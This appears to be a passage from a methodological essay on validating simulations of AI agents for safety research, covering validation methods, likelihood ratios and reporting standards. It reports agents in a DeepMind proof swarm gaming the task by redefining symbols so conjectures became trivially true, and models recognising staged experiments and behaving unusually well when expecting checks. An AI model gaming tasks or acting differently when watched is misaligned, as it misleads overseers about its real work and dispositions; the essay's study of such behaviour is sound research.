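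A case from Google DeepMind suggests that such cheating can start without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could make an unproved conjecture trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

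### When a built world reveals a disposition

Defenders of built worlds can reasonably say that researchers have to create a temptation to see how a model responds to it. Vaid's faulty test was artificial, but the agents chose how to respond to it. An artificial situation can reveal a model's dispositions if the prompt leaves the choice open and the agent has an honest option it can actually take. The researcher must also record the agent's own choice separately from what a narrator or guard does with it, and the agent must understand the situation, which Qwen often failed to do in the race game.

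Even then, the disposition may depend on the particular wording used. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a simulation of five agents that share a fishery and write their own laws. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity falls to 56, and it can sustain a catch of half that, or 28 per round. Each agent needs 7, so the lake can feed only four of them. The group must therefore find other resources, remove someone or let someone starve, but this follows from Rehm's decisions to build in the shortage and allow laws to remove members.

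How the agents vote is a finding, but small changes to the ballot change it dramatically. The same law removing a member passed 8% of the time when a preview named the victim and 55% when the removal would happen later. One added sentence could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A researcher who tried only one version could have reported that language models refuse to sacrifice themselves, or that they readily do so. To support either claim, the researcher would need to test many wordings and report the range.

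Models may also recognise the experiment. When *The PIMMUR Principles* gave six recent models the instructions from the simulations it reviewed, they correctly identified the purpose 65.2% of the time. Older models scored 50.8% on a smaller set. A model that recognises the town as staged might burn down a building because that seems to fit the story, or behave unusually well because it expects to be checked.

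## What would tie a simulation to learned agents

When a language model burns down a building in a simulated town, researchers learn how it behaves in that town. They have to compare the simulation with something outside it to learn how the model would behave elsewhere. Simulations with scripted agents need the same kind of comparison, and modellers have argued for decades about how to make it.

### Verification and validation

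Verification means checking that a program does what its author intended. A programmer could step through the small market by hand to confirm that a two-round bar keeps a seller out for two rounds. A program that passes verification can still fail validation, which means checking a model against the real system it is meant to represent, such as by finding out whether dishonest sellers ship faulty items 80% of the time.

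No model matches reality in every respect, so modellers usually ask whether a model is accurate enough for its purpose. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) call this operational validity in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. A model that helps an operator choose the length of a bar can ignore what the sellers' goods look like, but it has to get roughly right how sellers respond to longer bars.

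The easiest way to validate a model is to ask experts whether it looks plausible. For example, the manager of an online marketplace might recognise the small market's repeat offenders. Expert review can catch gross mistakes, but a wrong model can also produce familiar-looking results.

Researchers can also measure a model's inputs, for example by estimating the honest sellers' fault rate from sales records instead of assuming it is 5%. But agents with realistic habits can still interact in unrealistic ways, so measuring the inputs doesn't validate the model's results.

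A harder test requires the simulation to match several patterns in the real system's behaviour at once. For example, the economy with deceivers and the economy of equally careless agents had the same 14% harm rate, but a second check of the agents already caught would tell them apart. Suppose a wrong model has a 30% chance of matching any one pattern by luck. If the patterns are independent, its chance of matching three is 2.7%.

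Janssen, Lee and Radtke (2009), in *Pattern-Oriented Modeling of Commons Dilemma Experiments*, used this approach on data from an experiment in which people shared a resource. They identified three patterns in the data and tried to reproduce them with two simple scripts, one for agents that moved at random and one for greedy agents. Neither script matched the patterns, though either could have, so the failures are evidence that the participants were doing something else.

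The most demanding test is to predict data that nobody has seen. If a marketplace is about to introduce a bar, researchers can publish their forecast of the harm rate beforehand. Predicting a held-out part of an existing dataset is a weaker test, because a researcher who dislikes the first result can adjust the model and try again.

A model can predict well without describing the underlying process. The gas laws related pressure, volume and temperature long before anyone explained them by the motion of molecules. But someone choosing a new safety rule needs to predict behaviour under that rule, and a formula that merely fits behaviour under the old one may no longer work.

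### What 35 studies compared their agents with

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how researchers validate social simulations built from language models. They found 209 papers in a database search in March 2025 and also looked through reference lists. They kept 35 studies that aimed to reproduce human social behaviour with several interacting language-model agents. One person classified all the studies, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

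The table shows the main methods. Some studies had more than one, so the numbers add up to more than 35.

| What researchers compared the simulation with | Studies | Example of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known social patterns | 14 | Checking whether fake political news spreads faster than other fake news |
| Judgements by people or language models | 12 | Asking people to tell simulated Reddit conversations from real ones |
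| Data from people | 12 | Comparing agents' purchases with those of real Amazon customers |
| Similar models | 2 | Comparing a simulated social network with an older rule-based one |
| The model's own behaviour under changes | 1 | Changing the prompts to see how the results respond |

About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg consider an improvement on older agent-based modelling. But 15 of the 35 relied only on subjective judgements, and most used a single run.

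Some studies used another language model as the judge, which is partly circular because a model that tends to write a certain kind of conversation may also tend to rate it as realistic. Human judges have trouble too. Researchers who compared simulated and real conversations statistically found that the simulated ones were longer and more polite. The herd effect, in which early likes and dislikes influence later ones, was also stronger in a simulation of Reddit than it is among people.

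Comparing a simulation with well-known patterns is also risky because language models were probably trained on text describing those patterns. If simulated users form an echo chamber, the cause may be their interactions or the model's training on published research about echo chambers.

Larooij and Törnberg also found that many studies validated the wrong thing. Realistic writing is poor evidence that a simulation correctly shows how an algorithm changes what people share. SWARM's trial with Llama had a similar problem because it compared average scores but not responses to a tax or a freeze.

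Better checks can be expensive. Larooij and Törnberg consider a simulation with 100 agents, each of which has ten interactions in each of 100 steps. With 100 tokens of input and 100 of output per interaction, a run cost $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 on the larger GPT-4.1. Trying ten values of each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs. That would cost $5,000 on the cheap model and $100,000 on the larger one. (The review gives half a million dollars for the second figure, but this doesn't follow from its own prices.)

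In all 35 studies in this review, language models stood in for people, so the researchers had to show that the models behave like humans. A safety study may be about language models themselves, in which case its researchers don't have to show this. They still have to show that their prompts, tools and incentives resemble those of a real deployment, and that the models they tested resemble the ones people will use.

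### Matching the data or satisfying the participants

Modellers have also disagreed about what a simulation should match. In economics, Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta (2007), in *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, examined the problems of testing such models against data. Moss (2008), in *Alternative Approaches to the Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models*, wrote a critical reply, which summarises the three methods they discussed:

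- **Indirect calibration** starts from established statistical facts, such as the distribution of firm sizes. Researchers design the agents using evidence about individual behaviour, then keep only the parameter values that reproduce those facts.
- **Werker-Brenner calibration** uses existing knowledge to set a range for each parameter. Researchers run the model across these ranges, discard the values that fit the known facts poorly, and ask experts to narrow down the rest.
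- **The history-friendly approach** builds a model of one industry from detailed evidence about its past, then compares the simulated history with the real one.

All three methods assume that some real process generates the data and that a good model should generate similar data. Windrum and colleagues recognised that several models may fit equally well, as the two economies with a 14% harm rate do.

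Moss objects that societies go through sudden, unpredictable upheavals, such as financial crises, and that people may behave differently afterwards. A model that fits the quiet years before an upheaval may therefore fail after it. Moss knew of no model of any kind that had reliably forecast such upheavals, and concludes that validation can help calibrate a model but can't justify using it for forecasts.

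Moss instead recommends companion modelling, in which the people represented in a model help to design it and judge whether its agents behave as they do. One such model represented farmers in a river catchment in northern Thailand. Over 20 runs, its average mix of crops agreed with satellite maps to within about 80%. The model also showed the poorest farmers becoming steadily poorer, which seemed less realistic, so the researchers and their Thai colleagues began to reconsider the role of credit. Moss accepts that participants may endorse different models. The models are meant to make discussion more precise, and participants can discuss these disagreements too.

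Neither approach transfers easily to AI agents. The economists' methods need a record of past behaviour, and many kinds of AI agent have existed only briefly. For companion modelling, researchers can ask a language model how it would behave, but its answer may be wrong. In Huynh and colleagues' game with a shared fund, several models correctly identified the plan that paid better and then didn't follow it. The people who operate AI agents would be more useful participants, since they know what the agents can do and which of their mistakes cause trouble.

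The warning about sudden change applies strongly to AI, because a company can replace the model behind thousands of agents overnight. *Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics and Finance* (Fagiolo, Guerini and colleagues, 2017) reports that validation methods improved substantially in the decade after the survey by Windrum and colleagues. But even a simulation that perfectly fit the old model's behaviour might not fit the new model's.

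### A good fit that owed little to the agents

The Artificial Anasazi model is one of the best-known attempts to match an agent-based model to historical data. It simulates farming households in Long House Valley, in what is now Arizona, from AD 800 to 1350. Archaeologists had estimated how many households lived there each year and when the soil was dry. The modellers wanted to know whether environmental change could explain why the population suddenly disappeared.

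Each simulated household has five people and needs 800 kg of maize a year. When its plot can no longer feed it, the household moves to the nearest free plot. Households can also split, and each has a maximum age. With suitable settings, the number of simulated households follows the archaeological estimates closely, but this match alone may not show that the rules describe how the inhabitants lived.

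Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model and examined where the fit came from. Apart from random variation, a plot's harvest is

y × q × H,

where y is the usual yield for that part of the valley and that year's dryness, q is the quality of the plot, and H is a setting that scales every harvest up or down. In the northern part of the valley, y is 821 kg in an ordinary year. With H at its default of 1, a plot of quality 1 produces just enough for one household. The best fit came with H at 0.56, which reduces the harvest to 460 kg, so a plot needs a quality of about 1.74 to feed a household. A second setting, for how much harvests vary, rose from 0.1 to 0.4.

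These two settings largely determine the valley's carrying capacity, the number of households it could feed. Janssen compared the full model with a much simpler one that set the population equal to the carrying capacity each year, with no household decisions. Adding household behaviour improved the fit only modestly. Most of the match came from the environmental data and the two settings that adjusted them.

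The model could still help answer the original question. The modellers concluded that environmental change alone did not cause the final collapse, and this conclusion depends more on how many people the valley could feed than on how households chose their plots. But the model's close fit is weak evidence for the household rules.

In *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, Gunaratne and Garibay (2020) later tested other rules for choosing a plot. They listed nine factors, such as distance, land quality and number of neighbours, and four assumptions about where households got their information. A program combined these into rules, kept the rules that best fitted the population estimates, and recombined them to make new ones. Rules that favoured good land, either near other households or in a different part of the valley, fitted better than the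 original rule of moving to the nearest plot.

Gunaratne and Garibay overstate this result when they say it falsifies the assumption that closeness was the only factor. Population counts don't record why any household moved, and a rule can fit the counts better without being the one people used. Their conclusion has more support where it agrees with separate archaeological evidence, such as signs that villages belonged to larger political groups.

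Safety researchers could copy the comparison with carrying capacity by building a version of their simulation in which the agents make no decisions. For SWARM's harm charges, a one-line formula gives every welfare figure, so simulating the agents adds nothing. For the race experiment with human players, a model that ignored payoffs came fairly close to the observed rates of unsafe work. When such a simple version does almost as well as the full simulation, the full simulation's match provides little evidence about how the agents behave.

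### Could the result have been different?

A result is evidence for a hypothesis only if the result would probably have been different had the hypothesis been false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = P(result, if the hypothesis is true) / P(result, if it is false)

To update a belief, we multiply the odds we gave the hypothesis beforehand by this ratio. A ratio of 4 turns even odds into odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

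A stipulated result has a likelihood ratio of 1 for any hypothesis about real agents. For example, SWARM would have reported the same toxicity under its harm charges whether real AI agents respond strongly to such charges or ignore them. Running it with another thousand seeds would still provide no evidence about which is true.

A simulation can change our minds without new data by showing an unexpected consequence of its assumptions, as Schelling's did by showing that mild preferences can lead to segregation. A stipulated result is itself an assumption, so we don't discover anything when the simulation produces it.

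The small market provides an example of a test that could fail. Lengthening the ban from one round to two stops profit-maximising sellers from shipping faulty items, but only slightly reduces the harm scripted sellers cause. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether language-model sellers respond to profit as the profit-maximising sellers do, and gives that hypothesis a 50% chance.

The researcher could predict that the harm rate will be lower with the longer bar, but this would probably happen anyway, because a longer bar keeps careless and dishonest sellers out of the market for longer. A bolder prediction is that the harm rate will fall by at least half. The probabilities in the table are invented.

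| Result | Probability if sellers respond to profit | Probability if they don't | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm falls in the scripted market | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Harm falls at all with language-model sellers | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 58% |
| Harm falls by at least half with them | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| Harm does not fall by half with them | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 18% |

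The bold prediction is worth testing because the researcher would learn a lot from either result. A sceptic might dispute the probabilities and think that harm has a 40% chance of falling by half even if sellers don't care about profit, perhaps because the prompt makes the bar sound like a moral rebuke. The likelihood ratio would then be only 2, and a successful prediction would raise the sceptic's belief from 50% to 67%. The researcher could respond by rewording the prompt and running the test again.

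### Making a scripted study informative

The easiest improvement is to list the results that can be derived from the model without running the simulation, so that readers can concentrate on the others. For SWARM, the list would include the fall in welfare as ρ rises but not the increase in toxicity under a 30% tax. Making the list takes some algebra and perhaps a few days. The greater drawback is that the list may turn out to include a headline finding.

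Researchers can replace invented behaviour with measurements of real agents. They could put language models in the seller's role and count how many faulty items they ship, instead of assuming that a deceptive seller does so 80% of the time. If 30 of 200 items are faulty, the 95% interval for the fault rate is about 11% to 21%, and they should run the simulation across that range. They also need to know how common each kind of seller is, which is usually harder to find out. Collecting the data costs money, and someone has to inspect the items or write a program that can.

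But behaviour measured under one rule may change under another. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships in past data can break down when a government changes its policy. The sellers who shipped 30 faulty items did so when nobody was barring them. Their fault rate can serve as a starting point, but it doesn't measure the effect of barring sellers.

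The agents therefore need some way to adapt to the rule. A simple method is to give each scripted seller several possible responses, such as making better goods, hiding faults or returning under a new name, and let it choose whichever earns the most. This takes little computing, though the sellers can still do only what the researcher thought of. Learned agents may find other responses, but training them takes far more computing and may still miss the best response. They may also exploit bugs in the simulator that no real marketplace has.

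Before running learned agents, researchers should use the scripted model to make a prediction and register it publicly. Otherwise, they can adjust the script until it matches the agents' behavior. A useful registration includes the smallest effect that would count as success and the prediction of a simple baseline, such as no change. Registering a prediction takes little time, and it is valuable partly because the prediction can fail publicly. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, the failure of a registered prediction was more informative than the good fit they later obtained by adjusting their model.

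The next check is to test the simulation on models that weren't used to tune it. Researchers often adjust prompts and payoffs until one language model behaves sensibly, and the finished simulation may suit that model better than others. When they test new models, they should change nothing else. If a rule works on all five new models they try, the result is still compatible with the rule failing on up to 45% of similar models, even if the five were a random sample. Models from the same company are probably alike, so five of them would provide even less evidence. Each extra model costs money to test, and older ones may become unavailable before anyone can repeat the test, as Grok 4.1 Fast did before Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt their town.

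Finally, researchers can compare their simulations with records of real incidents. These records are incomplete, since companies choose what to disclose and may never notice the most successful deceptions. They also don't give a rate unless someone knows how many agents were running without incident. They may be more useful for checking how events unfold. For example, a simulation of how cheating spreads should reproduce what happened in the Google DeepMind swarm, where one agent's trick reached the others through a shared library. If it can do so only when the researcher plants the first cheat, it doesn't model how the cheating began.

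These steps build on one another, and few projects have the resources for all of them. A researcher with a laptop and a week could still list the results that can be derived on paper, give the scripted agents a few ways to respond, and publish a prediction for someone else to test.

### Saying what the model is for

How much of this work a study needs depends on what it is meant to show. Modellers distinguish several purposes, including illustrating an idea, explaining a past event and predicting a future one. The small market could serve any of these, but each would require different evidence.

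| Purpose | Possible claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | A longer bar can reduce harm and trade at the same time | One clear example with its assumptions stated |
| Explanation | Harm fell in a particular marketplace because repeat offenders spent more time barred | A match with several patterns in that marketplace's records, and evidence against rival explanations |
| Prediction | A two-round bar will cut harm by at least half | Repeated success in forecasting results that nobody knew beforehand |

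A model that succeeds at one purpose won't necessarily succeed at the next. An illustration needs no data, so it may represent a very unusual case. Explaining past events usually involves adjusting the model to fit them, which can make it fit accidents that won't recur.

Readers may also take an illustration for a forecast. In 1972, a group working for the Club of Rome, an international think tank, published a computer model of the world economy in which growth ended in collapse. The group warned that its graphs were not exact predictions, but said the model was already of some use to decision-makers. Many people criticised it as a forecast. Readers could make the same mistake with a safety paper that claims in its abstract that a rule "reduces harm" and explains in its discussion that the agents are only scripts.

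Reporting standards can help with this. The most widely used one for agent-based models is ODD, which stands for Overview, Design concepts and Details. An ODD description starts with the model's purpose, then covers the agents and their variables, the order of events, the ideas behind the design, the starting conditions, any outside data, and the details of each part of the program. Someone who followed it carefully would probably have written down how the tag model settled ties, which would have saved Edmonds and Hales a lot of investigation.

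ODD makes a model easier to understand and rebuild, but it doesn't require evidence that the model is right. A complete ODD description of SWARM could accurately state that honest agents draw their task progress from a bell curve around 0.8, without giving any reason to think that real agents do. Safety studies would be more useful with a table that gives the source of each behavioural rule and payoff, such as a measurement, an earlier study or the author's guess. Showing which conclusions reverse when a guess changes would make the table even more useful. The main drawback is the time it would take to make, though authors may also be reluctant to publish a table that consists mostly of guesses.

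### Systems that do not exist yet

Safety researchers can object that they cannot get this data. They want to choose rules for AI systems more capable than any that exist today, and waiting for records of those systems could mean waiting for the harm they hope to prevent. This is a serious objection, and without such records researchers cannot validate a forecast about those systems in advance. But they can still make other kinds of claim.

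One kind of claim is that something is possible. To show that a weak safety rule can backfire, Laufer and colleagues needed only a model with acceptable premises. A regulator who had assumed that any rule is better than none would learn something from this result, whatever future AI systems are like.

Researchers can also calculate bounds that hold however the agents behave. Suppose the operator of the small market discovers every faulty item and bars its seller for five rounds, and sellers can't return under new names. Each seller can then ship at most one faulty item every six rounds. Over a long run, the four sellers together can't average more than 0.67 faulty items per round, compared with 4 without the bar.

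The bound depends on what the operator can do rather than on the sellers' motives. If the operator finds only half of the faulty items, the bound rises to 1.14 per round. If sellers can freely open new accounts, the ban doesn't protect against them and the bound returns to 4. The operator can already test how many faults it finds by planting faulty items, and test the ban by hiring people to try to evade it. More capable sellers may be better at hiding faults, so the operator would have to repeat the tests as AI improves.

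Experiments with today's agents can also provide partial evidence about later ones. If a current model finds a way around a rule, a more capable one probably will too, unless it is less inclined to try. A current model's failure to find one is weaker evidence, because a more capable model may still succeed.

New models also appear every few months, so forecasts about them can be checked soon. A researcher could tune a simulation on today's models, publish a forecast of how the next model will respond to a two-round bar, and run the test on the day it comes out. If such forecasts held for several releases in a row, including some with large jumps in ability, we would have some reason to trust the next one. If they kept failing, a regulator would know not to rely on the simulation for systems further in the future.
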